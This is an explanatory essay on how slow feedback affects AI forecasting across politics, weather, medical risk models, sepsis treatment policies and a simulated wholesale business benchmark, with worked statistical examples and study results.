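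People on both sites also expected too many things to happen, and this bias was larger for questions that took longer to settle. Rethink Priorities fitted a rough correction to the forecasts of experienced PredictionBook users. It lowers a 50% forecast to 45% if the event is less than a year away, and to 32% if it is more than five years away. An AI system could beat such forecasters on long-range questions just by learning that most proposed events don't happen.

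### Weather next week and next winter

Weather forecasting has a long record, which political forecasting lacks. Traditional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move, while AI models learn from a reconstruction of past weather. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. A successor, GenCast, gives probabilities for the next 15 days. Its developers reported in 2024 that it beat the centre's probabilistic forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures. Since February 2025, the centre has run its own AI model alongside the physics-based one.

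A forecast for a whole winter seems to offer far less to learn from than a daily forecast. Forty-five years of records contain about 16,000 days, but a program that learned to predict each winter directly from the autumn before it would have only 45 examples. The climate has also warmed since the first of them.

In *Skilful global seasonal predictions from a machine learning weather model trained on reanalysis data* (2025), Kent, Scaife and colleagues forecast whole winters with ACE2, an AI model trained to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. They ran it repeatedly, six hours at a time, until it had simulated the full season. This meant ACE2 could learn from tens of thousands of six-hour steps instead of a few dozen winters. Over 23 winters, its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly affects European winters, had a correlation of 0.47 with what happened.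 It also forecast well in much the same regions as a leading physics-based model.

Most of the loss of accuracy between next week and next winter probably comes from the atmosphere, rather than from a shortage of past winters to learn from. The physics-based model works mainly from physical laws, so the shortage affects it much less, yet it performed about as well as ACE2. If it had done far better, the shortage would have been a likely cause. Small errors in the starting conditions grow until, after about two weeks, they swamp the detail of a forecast. Any predictability beyond that comes from slower influences, such as sea temperature.

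Seasonal forecasts are still hard to test because there are so few winters to test them on. With 23 winters, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0.07 to 0.74, which is too wide to show which of two good systems is better. ACE2 had also trained on some of those winters. Its forecast for the extreme winter of 2009–10 suggests that it may struggle with conditions outside its training data.

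This counts against the strict reading, since ACE2 learned from results six hours ahead and produced useful forecasts months ahead. But the method relies on the atmosphere following the same laws at every step, and on fairly complete measurements of its state. Nobody has a comparable description of a country's politics that a program could use to simulate events step by step until the next election.

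### Conditional questions

Some questions have few precedents however long researchers wait. Conditional questions are one example, such as how likely a stock-market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. The answer follows from two ordinary forecasts:

P(crash if the Democrats win) = P(crash and a Democratic win) / P(Democratic win).

If a forecaster puts the chance of a Democratic win at 40% and the chance of both a Democratic win and a crash at 10%, their forecast of a crash given a Democratic win should be 25%.

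The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that they didn't seem to fully understand the idea. In November 2026, researchers told him that AI was still behind the best superforecasters and that they expected gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether AI was better or worse than an average smart person, but expected a new experiment to give a clearer answer within months.

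ForecastBench's first round found a similar weakness. It paired ordinary questions and asked for the probability of each combination of answers, such as yes to the first and no to the second. The best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.076 for the superforecasters. This gap of 0.054 was about twice the gap of 0.026 on ordinary questions. The researchers didn't ask people about the combinations. They calculated the human forecasts by treating the two events as unrelated, which probably made people look worse than they were.

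Conditional questions also produce few scores, because nobody can check a forecast if its condition doesn't come true. Out of 1,000 questions whose conditions each have a 10% chance of coming true, only about 100 will yield a result, whether they take a week or ten years to settle. Weak AI performance on these questions could therefore come from a shortage of settled cases rather than delay.

Simulations can supply the missing cases. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, because researchers can replay a saved game as often as they like. They can make the condition true every time and count how often the second event follows. Researchers don't yet know whether skill at forecasting a game carries over to real politics.

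### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress has few precedents because each new generation of systems can do things no earlier one could. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how well AI would do by June 2025 on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts. The experts assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results AI actually achieved, and the superforecasters underestimated progress even more. In a separate study of biological risks, most experts expected AI to cross one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it had done so by early 2025.

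One such miss is weak evidence, because events with a 21% chance should happen about one time in five. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for the three benchmark results gives a 2% chance of all three happening, but the true figure is higher because the same advances raised all the scores. The stronger evidence is that the errors have gone in the same direction year after year. Forecasters also gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, and it has since solved one.

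Long waits are especially harmful when growth is rapid, because an error in the expected growth rate compounds over time. Suppose a quantity doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon has recently done, and a forecaster expects it to double every seven. The forecast will be too low by a factor of about three after one year and about 29 after three years.

More capable models may not fix this. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly stop, as can happen in epidemics and financial markets. On these problems, more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. The pattern also appeared in a simulated world, where the models could not have seen the answers. Forecasting AI progress may be a problem of this kind, because nobody knows how long the present growth will last.

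Extending a trend has sometimes worked well over shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute announced probable parity in July 2026, so this estimate was also too late, by about four months, but July was well within the interval.

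## Predicting what will happen to patients

Forecasts of heart disease and other common illnesses take years to check, but medical records go back decades and already contain millions of cases with known outcomes. Only the strict reading of Wei's argument, that the wait itself slows progress, implies that AI will lag at forecasting these illnesses.

### Medical histories as sequences

Health-record models learn to predict the next medical event much as language models learn to predict the next word. One person's history might contain high blood pressure at age 48, diabetes at 56 and a heart attack at 61. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to work with histories like this. The resulting model, Delphi-2M, takes in each diagnosis with the person's age at the time, along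 with sex, weight, smoking and drinking. It predicts which of 1,256 diagnoses, or death, will come next, and when.

Delphi-2M does this by giving every possible event i a rate, λᵢ. If the rates stay constant until something happens, then

P(next event is j) = λⱼ / Σ λᵢ, and the average wait for any event = 1 / Σ λᵢ.

Suppose the model gives a 60-year-old a rate of 0.02 per year for a heart attack and 0.48 for all other events combined. The chance that the next event is a heart attack is 0.02 / 0.5, or 4%, and the average wait for any event is two years. The rates rise with age even in people who never see a doctor, so the researchers added "no event" markers to the histories, about one every five years, to make the model update its rates.

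In training, the model predicts each event in a patient's history from the earlier ones, and a program adjusts it to make the true event and date more likely. Long gaps between events take no longer to learn from than short ones. To forecast further ahead, the model draws the next event and its date at random according to its predicted rates, adds them to the history and repeats, much as ACE2 simulated a winter six hours at a time. The model can therefore make a 20-year forecast without learning from many 20-year outcomes.

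### Measuring how well a model ranks patients

The usual score for these models is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, or AUC. It is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen person who develops the disease than for a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model gave risks of 8% and 3% to two people who later fell ill, and 5%, 2% and 1% to three who stayed well. There are six ways to pair an ill person with a well one. The model ranked five of the pairs correctly and one incorrectly (3% against 5%), so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Multiplying every risk by ten would not change the AUC, because it measures only how well the model ranks people, not how well calibrated it is.

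### Delphi-2M in Britain and Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running health study of about half a million volunteers. They tested it on another 100,639 participants, comparing people of the same sex and similar age so that the higher rate of illness among older people wouldn't raise the model's score. The average AUC across diseases was 0.76, and 97% of diagnoses scored above 0.5. The AUC for death was 0.97. Predictions for asthma stayed close to the average for a person's age and sex, while those for septicaemia (blood poisoning) differed widely between individuals.

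Some of these predictions were easy because one diagnosis often leads to a related one within weeks. When the model could use only information from at least ten years before a diagnosis, its average AUC fell to 0.70, which preserved over three quarters of its original advantage over chance.

The ten-year result is a backtest that slightly overstates how well the model would have predicted diagnoses at the time. Delphi-2M was trained on other people's records up to mid-2020, so when it used a history from 2008 to predict a diagnosis in 2018, its prediction reflected how common that diagnosis had become in the meantime. No forecaster in 2008 could have had that information. In a stricter test, the researchers gave the model only records up to July 2020, skipped a year, and checked its predictions against diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022. The average AUC was 0.69.

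The researchers also ran the same kind of test, without adjusting the model, on 1.93 million people in Danish health registries. This was an *external validation*, meaning a test on patients from somewhere other than where the model was trained. The average AUC was 0.67, only slightly lower than in Britain, even though the Danish data didn't include weight, smoking or drinking.

Delphi-2M is less impressive at predicting one person's diagnoses. Given medical histories up to age 60, it got 17% of diagnoses right in the first simulated year and under 14% twenty years later, compared with 12–13% for a forecast based only on age and sex. Medical history therefore adds very little after twenty years, though chance would limit any forecaster over so long a period.

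### Comparison with standard risk scores

Doctors already have risk scores for some of these diseases. Shmatko and colleagues compared Delphi-2M with several of them, including PREVENT, over periods of up to two years. Delphi-2M ranked people by risk about as well as the standard scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, and better than those for death. It didn't use the blood pressure and cholesterol readings that PREVENT uses. The comparison doesn't show whether Delphi-2M or PREVENT is better over the ten years PREVENT was designed for.

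Delphi-2M predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the past few months. Both predictions took equally long to verify, so the test probably did better because it provides information that a list of past diagnoses lacks. Toner gives this kind of missing information as an alternative explanation to slow feedback.

### More records and larger models

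If a shortage of known outcomes limits these models, training them on far more patients should make them far better. Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use for their records, runs a database called Cosmos that covers more than 300 million patients. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained models on 118 million of these patients, almost 300 times as many as Delphi-2M was trained on. The records also included laboratory results, prescriptions and procedures. To estimate the risk of an event, the models simulate a patient's future dozens of times and count how often the event occurs.

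Waxler and colleagues tested the models on 78 tasks and, for comparison, trained conventional programs for each task. The largest model, with 1 billion parameters, matched or beat the conventional programs on most tasks. It was weaker at predicting which members of the general population would develop a new disease within two years, where its AUC was higher than theirs for only one of six diseases. It did better on all six by another measure, which gives more weight to finding the few people who fall ill.

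The models predicted some illnesses much earlier than others. They flagged many patients with cancer or alcoholic liver disease well before diagnosis, but for acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas, they did barely better than chance until the day of diagnosis. Cancer and alcoholic liver disease develop slowly and leave traces in the patient's record, while a sudden illness may leave none. If acute pancreatitis leaves no early traces, more patients or faster feedback would do little to improve predictions of it.

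*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, November 2026) described a successor with 4.3 billion parameters. Its data covered 191 million patients, including 49 million children, and added measurements such as blood pressure and weight. The table compares it with the earlier billion-parameter model on adult patients.

| Prediction | Wait for the result | Change from the earlier model |
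|---|---|---|
| Length of a hospital stay | Days | Average error 3% smaller |
| Return to hospital | 30 days | AUC up from 0.772 to 0.799 |
| Blood tests after a change of treatment | 2–4 months | Average error 18–46% smaller |
| Six new diseases | 2 years | AUC from 1.7% lower to 1.9% higher |

The two-year predictions improved the least on the whole, as the strict reading predicts. But the largest improvement was for an outcome that takes months to check, and it probably has little to do with that delay. The new model records blood results in 30 ranges instead of 10, which makes small differences visible. The comparison of hospital stays was also uneven, because only the earlier model was given the patient's main diagnosis. The table is therefore weak evidence that waiting slows progress.

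The small improvement in disease prediction also counts against the lenient reading and the outcomes version of data abundance, both of which imply that AI should improve as fast in fields with many settled cases as it does in mathematics and programming. Irreducible uncertainty could explain the small improvement. If a record contains only so much information about a person's future, predictions will eventually stop improving, however many other people's records a model is trained on. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) supports this explanation. Larger models kept getting better at predicting the next entry in a record, but their predictions of prescriptions stopped improving at 11 million parameters, and their predictions of diseases stopped improving somewhere between 32 and 101 million.

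More data does allow developers to use larger models. Delphi-2M was trained on data from about 400,000 people, and its best size was around 2 million parameters. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) tested this by reducing its training data. The best model had 47 million parameters when trained on half the data or less, and 144 million when trained on all of it.

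Researchers disagree about how fast the data has to grow. Waxler and colleagues estimate that a developer with 100 times as much computing power should use about 11 times as much data and a model about 11 times as large. The formulas in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) imply 24 times as much data and a model only five times as large. If the second estimate is right, developers will run short of patient records sooner.

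### Predicting further ahead

Comparing the accuracy of predictions over different periods can be misleading if the patients differ. Nagarathnam and colleagues' model predicted deaths within a year of an outpatient visit with an AUC of 0.921, but deaths within three days of entering a hospice with an AUC of 0.837. Almost everyone in a hospice is close to death, so it is hard to tell who will die first, while the few outpatients who are very ill are easy to pick out because most are in no danger.

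*TEDDY* (Neeley, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by following the same patients at every distance. TEDDY is a small model trained on about 73 million diagnoses of 1.6 million children at Texas Children's Hospital. The table gives the median AUC across conditions, first for all available cases and then for only the children whose records allowed a prediction at every distance.

| Time before the first diagnosis | All cases | Same children throughout |
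|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.718 | 0.869 |
| Under 1 month | 0.761 | 0.832 |
| 1–6 months | 0.704 | 0.794 |
| 6–12 months | 0.675 | 0.760 |
| 1–2 years | 0.636 | 0.730 |
| Over 2 years | 0.597 | 0.644 |

TEDDY's accuracy falls steadily as it predicts further ahead, but any forecaster's would, so the table can't test the strict reading. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) comes closer. Its health-record model predicted cancers three years ahead better than a conventional program did one year ahead, so the better method gained more accuracy than was lost by predicting two years further ahead. This shows that AI can improve at three-year predictions, but not that it improves at them as quickly as at one-year predictions.

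### Rare diseases

A rare disease can take as long to appear as a common one but provides far fewer confirmed cases. If the number of cases matters most, AI should predict rare diseases less accurately than common ones.

TEDDY predicted rare conditions at least as well as common ones. Neeley and colleagues compared 225 conditions that each affected fewer than 5 in 10,000 children with 572 more common ones. For 202 of the 225 rare conditions, the whole 95% confidence interval for the AUC was above 0.5, the level expected by chance. The data covered 1.6 million children, so each rare condition had at most about 800 cases. Only 5% of the children were in the test group, so each AUC is imprecise because it rests on at most about 40 cases. But imprecision alone wouldn't make the rare conditions look better as a group.

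This counts against the outcomes version of data abundance, if abundance means having many cases of the disease being predicted. But the rare diseases may be easier to predict, which would hide the effect of having fewer cases. Many rare childhood diseases are genetic or present from birth and often lead to a series of other diagnoses before a doctor identifies them, whereas a common infection can strike a healthy child without warning. The study also left out conditions with too few cases to score, so its results don't cover diseases with only a handful.

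Second, TEDDY doesn't learn about each disease separately. It learned from 73 million diagnoses how illnesses tend to follow one another, and it can apply that knowledge to a disease with few cases in the data. On this view, the total number of records matters more than the number for any one disease. A cleaner experiment would delete most cases of a common disease from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much worse it predicted that disease.

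Models that simulate futures have a separate problem with rare events. Suppose one patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disease and another has a 1 in 200 chance. In 60 simulations, the disease will never appear for 94% of patients like the first and 74% of patients like the second. Most patients in both groups get an estimated risk of zero, so the model can't rank them. *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes the question as an input and gives a probability directly. On two of three sets of hospital records, its average AUC was 13–14% higher than that of a simulating model trained on the same patients, and its advantage was largest for rare outcomes. Some of the difficulty with rare events therefore comes from the simulation method rather than a shortage of cases.

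### Records of care instead of illness

A medical record shows when a doctor wrote down a diagnosis, which may be long after the illness began. If a model flags a patient three months before a diagnosis of liver disease, the warning may reflect early disease or the fact that a doctor had started ordering liver tests. Waxler and colleagues say their analysis of early warnings can't separate the two.

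Delphi-2M also learned patterns caused by gaps in the data. UK Biobank had hospital records for some participants and periods but not others. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates about ten times higher for people who already had a hospital record. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that missing data explains some of this difference, though hospital patients are also often sicker.

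Medical practice also changes. Waxler and colleagues split their patients into training and test groups at random, so both groups received care in the same years. The results don't show how well a model would do a few years later, when doctors use different tests and drugs. This is the only way that long waits clearly do harm even with millions of records, because records with known ten-year outcomes are at least ten years old.

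### Sepsis: quick results and slow progress

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can develop within hours, so hospitals soon learn whether a warning was right. In 2018 Epic released a program that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Independent tests, including a prominent one in 2021, found that it often did poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One likely reason is that the program used antibiotic prescriptions as a sign of sepsis, and a doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection.

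Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. In August 2025, the new version was in use at 95 healthcare organisations, and the old one was still in use at more than 100.

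Most of the warnings are false alarms even when the AUC is high, because sepsis is uncommon. At the site with an AUC of 0.92, about 18 visits in 1,000 led to sepsis. An alarm set to catch 60% of cases would flag about 11 of those 18 visits and about 40 others, so about one warning in five would be correct.

Wong and colleagues also compared the program with doctors. They took a doctor's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture (a laboratory test for infection) as the moment the doctor suspected sepsis. The program's correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that moment, depending on the site. This doesn't mean that the program was better than the doctors, because the comparison counted only warnings that came before the doctor acted, and the alarm missed 40% of cases. The hospitals were also using the program's warnings, so some doctors may have ordered tests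 because of them.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) removed that last problem by hiding the scores from doctors. The study tested the second version against three official definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals.

| Definition | Used mainly for | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
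| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Rating hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The number of sepsis cases among the same patients more than doubles from one definition to another. The Sepsis-3 definition also depends on what doctors do, because it requires a suspected infection, which a computer infers from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspects doesn't count as a case, and a program that correctly warned about that patient would be marked wrong.

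When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The program may therefore have been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. But sepsis was probably more common among these patients, since the measure that gives more weight to finding true cases rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Patients who are all fairly ill are harder to rank, which could explain part of the fall. In Wong and colleagues' study, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they used scores from before doctors suspected sepsis.

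Waiting time doesn't easily explain the history of these programs. Results arrive within hours or days, yet Epic took four years to replace a weak program, and Wong and colleagues' study of the replacement appeared more than three years after its release. Sepsis fails two of Wei's other conditions, because doctors don't agree on what counts as a correct answer and the available labels track the illness only loosely. This supports the broader feedback-loop explanation, in which checks must be accurate as well as quick.

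A program that doctors use can also change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. If a warning leads a doctor to treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and the warning looks like a false alarm. If a warning leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders can help a borderline patient meet the definition. Records made after doctors start using a program are therefore harder to learn from than earlier ones.

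### Testing whether predictions help patients

None of these scores measures whether patients live longer. A correct warning is useless if the doctor already knew, if no treatment helps or if staff have stopped responding to alarms. Nagarathnam and colleagues say prospective studies must still test their model's usefulness before hospitals can rely on it routinely.

A randomised trial can measure the benefit directly. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in South Korea of a program that predicts when a ward patient's heart is about to stop. In its *stepped-wedge* design, groups of patients, such as those in one hospital or ward, all start with ordinary care and switch to the program at different times, in random order. Researchers can compare groups that have switched with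 groups that haven't over the same period, so they won't mistake a general improvement in care for a benefit of the program.

The strict reading is more convincing for trials like this than for prediction. Developers can test a new version of a prediction model on old records in an afternoon, but those records don't show what doctors would have done with its warnings. To learn whether a new version saves more lives, developers may have to run another trial and wait for the results.

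## Choosing actions whose effects appear late

A program may correctly predict that a patient will die but be unable to identify which treatment would save them. Medical records contain the result of the treatment each patient received, but no amount of waiting will reveal the *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened if the doctor had done something else.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

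Suppose doctors gave a drug to 500 of 1,000 patients and chose mostly the severely ill ones.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 400 died (40%) | 50 of 100 died (50%) |
| Mild | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
| All | 165 of 500 died (33%) | 90 of 500 died (18%) |

The drug helped both severely ill and less ill patients. Yet 33% of treated patients died, compared with 18% of untreated patients, because 80% of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with 20% of the untreated patients. The same effect, known as Simpson's paradox, made long-range forecasts on PredictionBook look accurate.

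A program that only predicts deaths can use these records without adjustment. If it knows that a patient received the drug but not how ill they were, the right forecast is a 33% chance of death. A program that used the same figures to choose treatments would withhold a drug that saves lives.

Researchers can repair this by *adjustment*. They compare patients of equal severity, then weight each group by its share of all patients. If a is the treatment and s the severity, the death rate if everyone received a is

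Σₛ P(death | a, s) · P(s).

Half the patients are severely ill, so the death rate would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5% if everyone took the drug and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% if no one did. Treating everyone would therefore prevent 75 deaths per 1,000 patients.

Adjustment works only for differences that appear in the records. Suppose the records wrongly list a fifth of the severe patients as mild, in both the treated and untreated groups. The same calculation then gives a death rate of 28.3% with the drug and 27.1% without it, so the drug looks slightly harmful again. If the records of a million patients had the same error, the estimates would be more precise but still wrong.

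A *confounder* is anything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. No statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every confounder, according to *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). Researchers have to ask doctors what influenced their decisions and whether anyone recorded it. A trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random, which on average gives both groups the same share of severely ill patients, even if nobody recorded how ill they were.

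### Learning treatment rules from records

A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment for every condition a patient might be in. Gottesman and colleagues explain how a program can learn one, using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. The method has four steps:

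1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour periods, and sort the measurements from each period into groups of similar patients.
2. Divide the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which makes 25 possible treatments.
3. Give a reward if the patient survives and a penalty if the patient dies, with nothing in between.
4. Estimate how patients in each group fared after each treatment, and choose the treatments with the highest expected reward.

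Nobody can safely try such a policy on patients just to see whether it works. Researchers therefore estimate its value from past patients whom doctors happened to treat as the policy recommends. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives each past patient the weight

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

where π is the probability that the new policy would choose treatment aₜ for a patient in condition sₜ, and b is the probability that a doctor would. If the policy always chooses a single treatment for each condition, a patient's weight is zero unless every one of their treatments matched.

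Few patients receive treatment that matches the policy throughout their stay. If doctors agreed with the policy 60% of the time in each period, only about 0.1% of patients with an average stay of 13 periods would match throughout. In the study's test set of 3,855 patients, an average of 25 counted towards the estimate, and their stays were much shorter than usual. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients counted. A large archive of cases with known outcomes can therefore contain very few that help evaluate a new treatment policy.

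Those few patients may also be unrepresentative. One version of the method ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy, because it counted only patients who had needed neither and were less ill to begin with.

The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program estimated that something doctors rarely tried might work better. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the first step with a different random start, the new policy matched the original on only about a quarter of treatments.

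### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) applied this approach in a system called the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They estimated that its choices were on average reliably better than those of human doctors. They found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses that matched the system's.

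The second finding is weak evidence. A few months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues had plotted death rates against the gap between the doses doctors gave and those a learned policy recommended. Death rates were lowest where the gap was zero, but this was also true for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so patients whose doses are far above almost any recommendation are more likely to die. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote that warning.

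Other critics, Jeter and colleagues, tested a policy of giving no drugs and found that it usually scored better than the doctors. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers replied that the no-drug score counted only the healthiest patients. They added that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This answers the objection about the no-drug policy, but it does not establish that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice were otherwise like the rest.

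The reply also says that the system chose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of its 750 patient groups, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, while in the other 237, 5% or fewer had. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) explains why rare treatments are a problem for this kind of learning. Common treatments for very ill patients have reliably poor results, while a rare one may look good because a few patients happened to survive.

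In one check, the developers simulated patients receiving the doctors' usual treatments. The simulation predicted that 22.47% would die, very close to the 22.5% in the records. But choosing a treatment also requires predicting what would happen to patients who received something else, which this check could not test.

The developers of the AI Clinician rewarded it when patients survived for 90 days, because treatments that improve short-term signs such as blood pressure can worsen long-term survival. The hospital records already contained the 90-day results, so waiting was not the main difficulty. The developers described the system as nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients, since they had tested it only on past cases.

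### Newer policies and the return of the wait

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, asked the narrower question of when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors usually treat the condition with norepinephrine and can add vasopressin as a second drug. The researchers trained a program on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, then tested the resulting rule mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

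The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of those patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. After adjustment, patients had lower odds of dying when their treatment was similar to the rule's advice (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients died in hospital. An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that rate to about 36%, a large benefit if the treatment caused the reduction.

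The study covered far more hospitals than the AI Clinician's training data, and the researchers ran several checks for confounding. But the data left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, either of which might affect both treatment and survival. The rule also differed greatly from normal practice, since at least 56% of patients never received a drug that it recommended. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a clinicians' review of the study, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials don't refute the rule, because vasopressin could help if doctors start it at the right moment.

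Researchers can use expert opinion to judge a treatment without waiting for the patient's outcome. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how AI advice affected critical care doctors' choice of treatments, and used experts' ratings to define the best choice in each case. However, such ratings would undervalue any treatment that was better than the experts realised.

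A randomised trial has since tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, which was to give less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to receive either early vasopressors and little fluid, or more fluid first. The second group received about 1.1 litres more fluid over the first day. The median patient in each group spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 2.7 days.

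The trial's results make a large average benefit from less fluid and earlier vasopressors unlikely, at least for emergency patients. However, the trial did not test the AI Clinician itself, which recommends different doses for different patients and might help some of them even if the average patient gains nothing.

The trial enrolled its first patient in October 2021 and its last in November 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. The 90-day wait for each patient's outcome accounts for only about 5% of that time. Enrollment took most of it, because the 51 sites together enrolled about 21 patients a month. If developers had to run a trial like this before each revision of a policy, they could make about two revisions in ten years, and hardly more even if outcomes were instant.

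Old records can't replace trials for a treatment that doctors haven't used. Perchet and colleagues showed that two or three well-designed batches of patients can be enough to choose between existing treatments. Developing a new policy by trial and error would take many more batches.

### A simulated business that loses customers

Business records have similar gaps. A sales log lists what customers bought, but not what they would have bought if the shelves had been full. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler in which a language model buys the stock for 90 days. Each morning the model checks sales records and suppliers' prices, places orders and writes notes. It needs the notes because every morning starts a new conversation.

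The business sells to shoppers and to six restaurant and catering customers. In some of the simulated quarters, a restaurant that receives less than it ordered orders less in later weeks. If deliveries are 10% short for three weeks, the business loses two thirds of a customer's orders. The buyer can prevent this with *shortfall cover*, which fills any gap from a local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

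Bansal and colleagues ran 16 leading models 859 times and compared them with programs that don't use a language model. The simplest program follows a fixed buying rule. It estimates demand from the past 14 days and orders mostly from the cheapest supplier.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program based on wholesalers' practices | $10,795 |
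| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest of the 16 models | −$8,667 |

Only three of the 16 models beat the fixed rule on average, and none of them did so reliably in every run.

The researchers also read nine models' notes and reasoning from 323 quarters in which shortfalls could drive customers away. In 69 of these quarters (21%), the model wrote that customers were ordering less because of its own earlier shortfalls. It then protected all six customers within three days in only 12 quarters (4% of the 323). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it that quickly. In one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on the cover until day 71.

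These counts somewhat understate the models' performance. Some models protected most customers early, so they had few losses to detect and little protection left to add. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon covered every customer and GPT-6 Astra covered 93.5% of the products customers ordered. Even so, no model clearly added more protection after day 14 than it did in quarters without this danger.

These failures are partly a problem of credit assignment, because by the time orders fall, the buyer has made weeks of other decisions that might have caused the drop. Calendar delay can't be the cause, since simulated weeks pass as fast as the model can make its decisions.

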